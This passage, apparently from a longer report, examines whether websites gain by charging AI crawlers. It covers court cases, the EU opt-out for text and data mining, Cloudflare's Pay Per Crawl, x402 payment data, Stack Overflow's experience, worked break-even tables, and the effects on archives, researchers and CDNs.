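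A site may do better by suing under its own terms of use. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract and four related wrongs, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing 100,000 alleged visits by its bots. She was deciding only which court should hear the case. But if other courts agree that repeated visits can bind a bot's operator to a site's terms, a publisher could sue over unpaid crawling without proving that it had a lock. The claim has to rest on a real promise, because Stein held in the Ziff Davis case that federal copyright law displaces a claim that an AI company unjustly enriched itself by training on a publisher's work.

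### Fair use and the European opt-out

Fair use can excuse copying, but it doesn't require a site to send the page. A publisher can still charge crawlers for access even if courts decide that all training is fair use, though access is then all it would be selling.

US district courts disagreed in 2025 about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the judge rejected fair use for a company that trained a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the authors suing it produced too little evidence of harm to their market, though the judge thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

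This uncertainty affects what an AI company should pay a publisher. If the company sees a 20 percent chance that a court will make it pay $50,000, it should be willing to pay about $10,000 now to remove the risk. A ruling for either side would immediately change that amount. The *Bartz* decision also gives AI companies a reason to obtain their copies lawfully, which makes paying tolls more attractive. But paying a small toll to fetch a page could give a company the lawful copy it needs to claim fair use for training, so a publisher that sells pages for live answers should prohibit training in its written terms.

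The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing it by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right. For work published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Once a publisher has reserved the right, a company needs its permission to mine the work, and the publisher can charge for that permission. Research organisations can mine for scientific purposes regardless of any reservation. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

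Few publishers use tdmrep.json, the file designed for reserving rights over text and data mining. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that only 4 percent of the 194 publishers that blocked GPTBot also had one. The others may still have their rights, because robots.txt is machine-readable too, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey it. But blocking GPTBot by name may not reserve those rights against anyone else. Relying on a sentence in the terms of use is riskier still. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that a photo agency's plain-language ban did not count as machine-readable when a research group copied its pictures in 2021. A publisher with European readers can add a general reservation in a file that takes minutes to write, without blocking any bots.

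## Judging whether charging works

Whether charging AI crawlers leaves a site better off depends on how the site treated them before. If it blocked them, it loses no visitors by charging, and any payment is a gain. If it let them in free, it may lose links and citations from every operator that refuses to pay.

### What to count

| Question | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which bots paid? | Paid fetches, sorted by operator | The number of 402 responses |
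| How much did the site keep? | Money received, less fees, refunds and staff time | Bot requests multiplied by the price |
| How many bots left? | Each bot's requests before and after the change | A fall in named bots while disguised ones increase |
| What visibility did the site lose? | Visits from each AI service and search engine | A change in total visits that has another cause |
| Who else lost access? | Refused requests from archives, researchers, small firms and readers | The number of complaints, because many people leave without writing |

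A 402 response quotes a price whether or not the crawler pays, so the billion a day that Cloudflare reported in 2025 are weak evidence of payment. According to Godberry Studios, a small seller of scraping tools, the count also covers every 402 on the network, including those unrelated to AI crawlers.

Traffic changes for many reasons, so comparing the month before charging began with the month after gives weak evidence. Splitting the archive at random, as in a test of blocking, and charging for only one half gives better evidence. But a crawler operator might take more from the free half, which would make charging look less profitable than it would be across the whole site.

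A policymaker also needs totals that no single site can see, such as how much each intermediary paid out, how many sites it paid, and how much went to the largest ones. A publisher can't tell from its own accounts whether it gained visitors that a competitor lost by charging.

### Stack Overflow's bots stop asking

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was already licensing its archive to AI companies and blocking many other AI crawlers with a 403 error. Staff tracked the bots in a spreadsheet until the blocklist became unwieldy. The company then joined Pay Per Crawl, where it could pick bots from a ready-made list and set a rate for them.

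In a conversation published by Stack Overflow (2026), Josh Zhang, one of its engineers, said that some bots stopped sending requests after they got a 402 instead of the 403 they used to get.

Those bots were getting no pages before the change, so Stack Overflow lost no visibility when they left, and it no longer had to answer their requests. But it didn't say which bots stopped, how many there were or how long they stayed away. Zhang's explanation is also only one of several. A crawler's software may treat a 402 differently from a 403 without anyone at the company reading either. Or the bots may have come back in disguise. Zhang says that scrapers now run full browsers and imitate people well enough to use up ads meant for human readers. To rule this out, Stack Overflow would have to check whether suspicious browser traffic rose as the named bots disappeared.

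Neither the conversation nor Stack Overflow's follow-up article, *Beyond block or allow* (2026), names a crawler that paid or gives any revenue figures. Janice Manningham, who works on the company's product strategy, said she hoped the 402 responses would lead the people behind the bots to supply payment details. She had also noticed bots from companies outside the AI race, which might want some of the data without a full licence.

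Will Allen, a Cloudflare vice-president, said a 402 response can also prompt a crawler's operator to call and negotiate a contract. He said other customers may make some automatic sales but benefit more from these contracts. A site should therefore ask new licensees what made them call, and shouldn't count those that would have called anyway as successes for the 402.

### Who is known to pay

No large AI company is publicly known to pay by the crawl, and Cloudflare still had not named its paying crawlers when Rijo wrote about Pay Per Crawl in November 2026. Southern reported that OpenAI pays for hints about which pages have changed, but this doesn't show that it pays for the pages themselves.

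A small site owner reported five payments from 5,811 crawler visits, a rate of 0.09 percent. Google's pilot and the large contracts bring publishers money, but neither charges for each page fetched.

Besides API2PDF, VAR/LOG/CZ names three sellers on the Monetization Gateway, none of which sells news:

- Cloudflare's own AI Gateway sells the use of AI models, request by request.
- Ceramic.ai sells searches of an index of more than 40 billion pages, at a fixed price each.
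- Stocktwits sells data on investors' opinions and on which shares are attracting attention.

Grigera Naón, who covered the launch for *Fortune*, names no buyers. The beta is open only in the US, so early sales would be weak evidence of demand elsewhere. Ceramic.ai has also agreed to pay for publishers' content through Pay Per Use, though not by the crawl.

### How much of x402 is real buying

Outsiders can count x402 payments, unlike Pay Per Crawl payments, because public blockchains record them. Coinbase counted 169 million payments by 590,000 buyers to 100,000 sellers in x402's first year, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge*.

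Many of those payments were not real purchases. Traders can send money between their own wallets to make a project look busy, a practice called wash trading, and developers send small payments to test their software. Artemis, a blockchain data company, tries to identify such payments. Four Pillars reports that Artemis classed an average of 64 percent of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. Artemis keeps its exact method secret so that projects can't evade it, which also prevents others from checking the result.

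According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, Visa and Artemis later counted $19 million in x402 volume after removing the wash trading and tests they could identify, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for roughly 90 percent of it. Visa's *Agentic Payments* dates the data to 21 April 2026.

Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, went further and estimated how much of the money came from AI agents. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells tools for monitoring blockchain payments. The analysis began with every payment through known x402 facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025. It then removed:

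1. wallets that paid themselves;
2. bulk payments that came from only one or two payers;
3. sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

An agent and an ordinary script leave the same record on a blockchain, so Hodge applied two tests to the remaining money, about half the total. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer had either registered publicly as an agent or bought from more than one seller.

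| What Hodge counted, May 2025 to September 2026 | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All settled payments (198.9 million transactions) | $52.7 million | 100% |
| Likely commerce, after the three removals | $25.6 million | 49% |
| Possibly from agents, by the looser test | About $1.9 million | 3.6% |
| Probably from agents, by the stricter test | About $154,000 | 0.3% |

Even the $25.6 million includes speculation. In late 2025, much of the trade Hodge could identify looked like people creating new joke cryptocurrencies. In the first half of 2026, most of it went through a single payment contract.

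Hodge puts agents' spending in 2026 at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That range seems to follow the stricter test, which gives an average of about $9,600 a month over the whole period. At a tenth of a cent per page, $11,000 would buy 11 million pages, and the BBC says bots take at least 10 million pages from it every day.

These tests could miss the sales that publishers care about most. A crawler that paid a newspaper the same tenth of a cent for every page would look like a script, because its payments never varied. A newspaper with only five AI companies as customers would be excluded even earlier, because it had fewer than ten buyers. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may undercount agents that keep using one service. But the analysis sorts merchants into AI services, financial services, data and developer tools, and speculative tokens, and gives no separate figure for articles. The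 x402 totals therefore can't establish how much publishers earn, and they are a poor basis for forecasting a site's sales.

### A month's account for one million requests

Suppose a site receives a million requests a month from AI bots and has let them in free until now. The account below rests on these assumptions:

- The price is $0.001 a fetch, the minimum on Pay Per Crawl.
- The fee is either 5 or 30 percent. Both are guesses, because Cloudflare hasn't published its share. Cloudflare adds 5 percent when customers buy credits for AI Gateway, a different product.
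- The AI companies send one visitor for every 500 requests, close to Anthropic's ratio in October 2026, which comes to 2,000 visitors a month.
- Each visitor is worth two cents.
- Operators that pay keep fetching as many pages as before.
- Operators that don't pay get no pages, and their services may stop linking to the site.
- Charging takes no staff time and saves no server costs.

The site's monthly gain is its paid fetches × $0.001 × (1 − the fee), minus the visitors it loses × $0.02.

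| Share of requests paid for | Income before fees | After a 5% fee | Gain if the site also loses 500 visitors | Gain if it loses 1,000 | Gain with a 30% fee and 1,000 visitors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | −$10 | −$20 | −$20 |
| 5% | $50 | $47.50 | $37.50 | $27.50 | $15 |
| 50% | $500 | $475 | $465 | $455 | $330 |

With a 5 percent fee, the site needs about 21 paid fetches to make up for one lost visitor. If it loses 1,000 visitors, it breaks even when operators pay for 2.1 percent of requests. A 30 percent fee raises the break-even point to only 2.9 percent. The share of requests that operators pay for therefore matters much more to this site than the fee.

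At the small site owner's payment rate of 0.09 percent, this site would sell about 860 fetches and keep 82 cents. Losing 41 visitors would cancel out that income.

Two of the assumptions make charging look too profitable. If the owner spends two hours a month checking logs and bills, at an assumed $50 an hour, the break-even point with 1,000 lost visitors rises from 2.1 to 12.6 percent. Operators would also probably cut their repeat visits to unchanged pages once they had to pay, and Cloudflare estimates that these visits make up more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots. In the 50 percent row, losing half the sales would reduce the income after fees from $475 to $237.50.

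Saved server costs count in favour of charging. If a site spends ten cents on every 1,000 pages it serves, refusing 950,000 requests a month would save it up to $95, more than it earns from the 5 percent that pay. The saving could be the main benefit for a site whose pages are expensive to serve, such as a database that runs a new search for each request, but the site could save the same money by simply blocking crawlers.

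If all million requests came from Googlebot instead, they would bring about 263,000 visitors worth $5,263, based on Google's October ratio of 3.8 pages fetched for each visitor sent. Even if Google paid for every fetch, the site would keep only $950, so losing 18 percent of those visitors would cancel the gain. To make up for losing all of them, the site would have to charge about 0.55 cents a fetch and Google would have to pay every time.

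A site that already blocks AI bots can leave lost visitors out of the calculation. It gains once the payments cover the owner's time. If that time is worth $100 a month, covering it takes about 105,000 paid fetches a month. Stack Overflow was in roughly this position when it switched from blocking bots to charging them.

### Archives, researchers and small AI firms

Sites were closing to crawlers before any of these payment systems existed. According to Chowdhury, Longpre and colleagues' audit of 14,000 domains found that by April 2024, robots.txt files restricted more than 5 percent of all the text in the three training datasets. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of one of them, C4. Those sites refused bots rather than charging them, so the audit can't show how prices affect researchers.

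Charging lets researchers with a budget copy pages that a block would deny them. At the minimum price of a tenth of a cent a page, copying a million pages costs $1,000, which a funded project might be able to pay but a doctoral student might not. Archives would face much larger bills because they copy far more pages. An archive that fetched two billion pages a month would owe $2 million a month if every site charged it the minimum.

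Creative Commons gave paid crawling cautious support in December 2025, according to Godberry Studios. It worried that rich AI companies would buy access while researchers and non-profit groups could not, and it asked sites to keep access free for uses in the public interest. A site can do this with its own settings, and Chowdhury's sample terms let archives copy full articles for free. But the site still has to verify which crawlers belong to archives, and an archive that can't sign its requests may miss the exemption.

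AI companies can also avoid paying a site by copying its pages from an archive. Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's access in August 2025, saying that AI companies had taken Reddit's posts from the archive's copies. A publisher could instead exempt an archive that agrees to limit bulk downloads or wait a few months before releasing new pages. That would protect the sale of recent articles and still preserve them.

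A small AI company pays the same price per page as a large one but has much less money. Godberry Studios gives the example of a scraper that takes 100,000 pages a day. If a fifth of them cost one cent each, the bill is $200 a day, or about $6,000 a month. At the minimum price, it would be about $600 a month. The company can reduce the bill by fetching only the pages it needs, and Cloudflare gives registered crawlers a list of the sites that charge so they can plan.

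Planning doesn't remove the advantage of companies that started earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic trained models on pages they collected before sites began to charge, while a newcomer has to pay for the same archive today. Still, a newcomer can more easily afford per-page prices than the multi-million-dollar contracts large publishers sign. A policymaker could check which effect is stronger by asking how many paying operators are small, and how many small operators received a price and left without paying.

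### CDNs as toll collectors

A CDN that sets the default rules for bots, categorizes each bot and collects the payments has much power over the market. If it miscategorizes a bot, that bot may face a price or a block on thousands of sites at once.

Cloudflare is also reaching more small sites through GoDaddy, which hosts millions of them. Godberry Studios reports that the two companies agreed in April 2026 to build Cloudflare's controls for allowing, blocking or charging AI bots into GoDaddy's service. Amazon offers an alternative, and InfoQ found that it charged nothing for x402 beyond its normal firewall prices. But Cloudflare and Amazon both depend on Coinbase to verify payments, so a site that switches between them still relies on the same intermediary.

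Cloudflare replies that site owners make the decisions. Allen told Stack Overflow that Cloudflare takes no view on whether bots or AI are good or bad, and that "you should get to decide" what happens to your content. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) likewise says the company gives owners the tools to see who is visiting, choose whom to admit and charge for access.

This description fits Stack Overflow, whose engineers chose which bots to charge. It fits less well where an owner has never opened the settings, because Cloudflare has then made the choice. Stack Overflow also shows why sites accept the arrangement. Zhang said his team would have to be much bigger if it tracked every crawler's registration and addresses itself. A site that depends on a CDN for that work can't easily leave over a fee or default it dislikes.

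A site's owner can run some of the checks with a program like Chowdhury's terms.txt, but one site gets too little traffic to reveal much about bots that hide. A CDN can compare a suspicious visitor's behaviour across millions of sites.

The two approaches can work together. In Chowdhury's design, a CDN can pass a signed request unchanged to the site's own server, which checks it and charges for it. The CDN still absorbs floods of traffic and looks for disguised bots, but it no longer sets the terms or holds the only record of sales. A site could then change CDNs and keep its prices, customers and records.

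Regulators could make the remaining dependence less risky without running a payment system. They could require a CDN above a certain size to publish its share of each payment, warn site owners before changing a default, and give a bot's operator reasons and a chance to appeal when it changes the bot's category. Publishing the share would matter most to sites with many paying crawlers. A small AI firm would benefit more from the appeal, because one wrong label could cut it off from a large part of the web.
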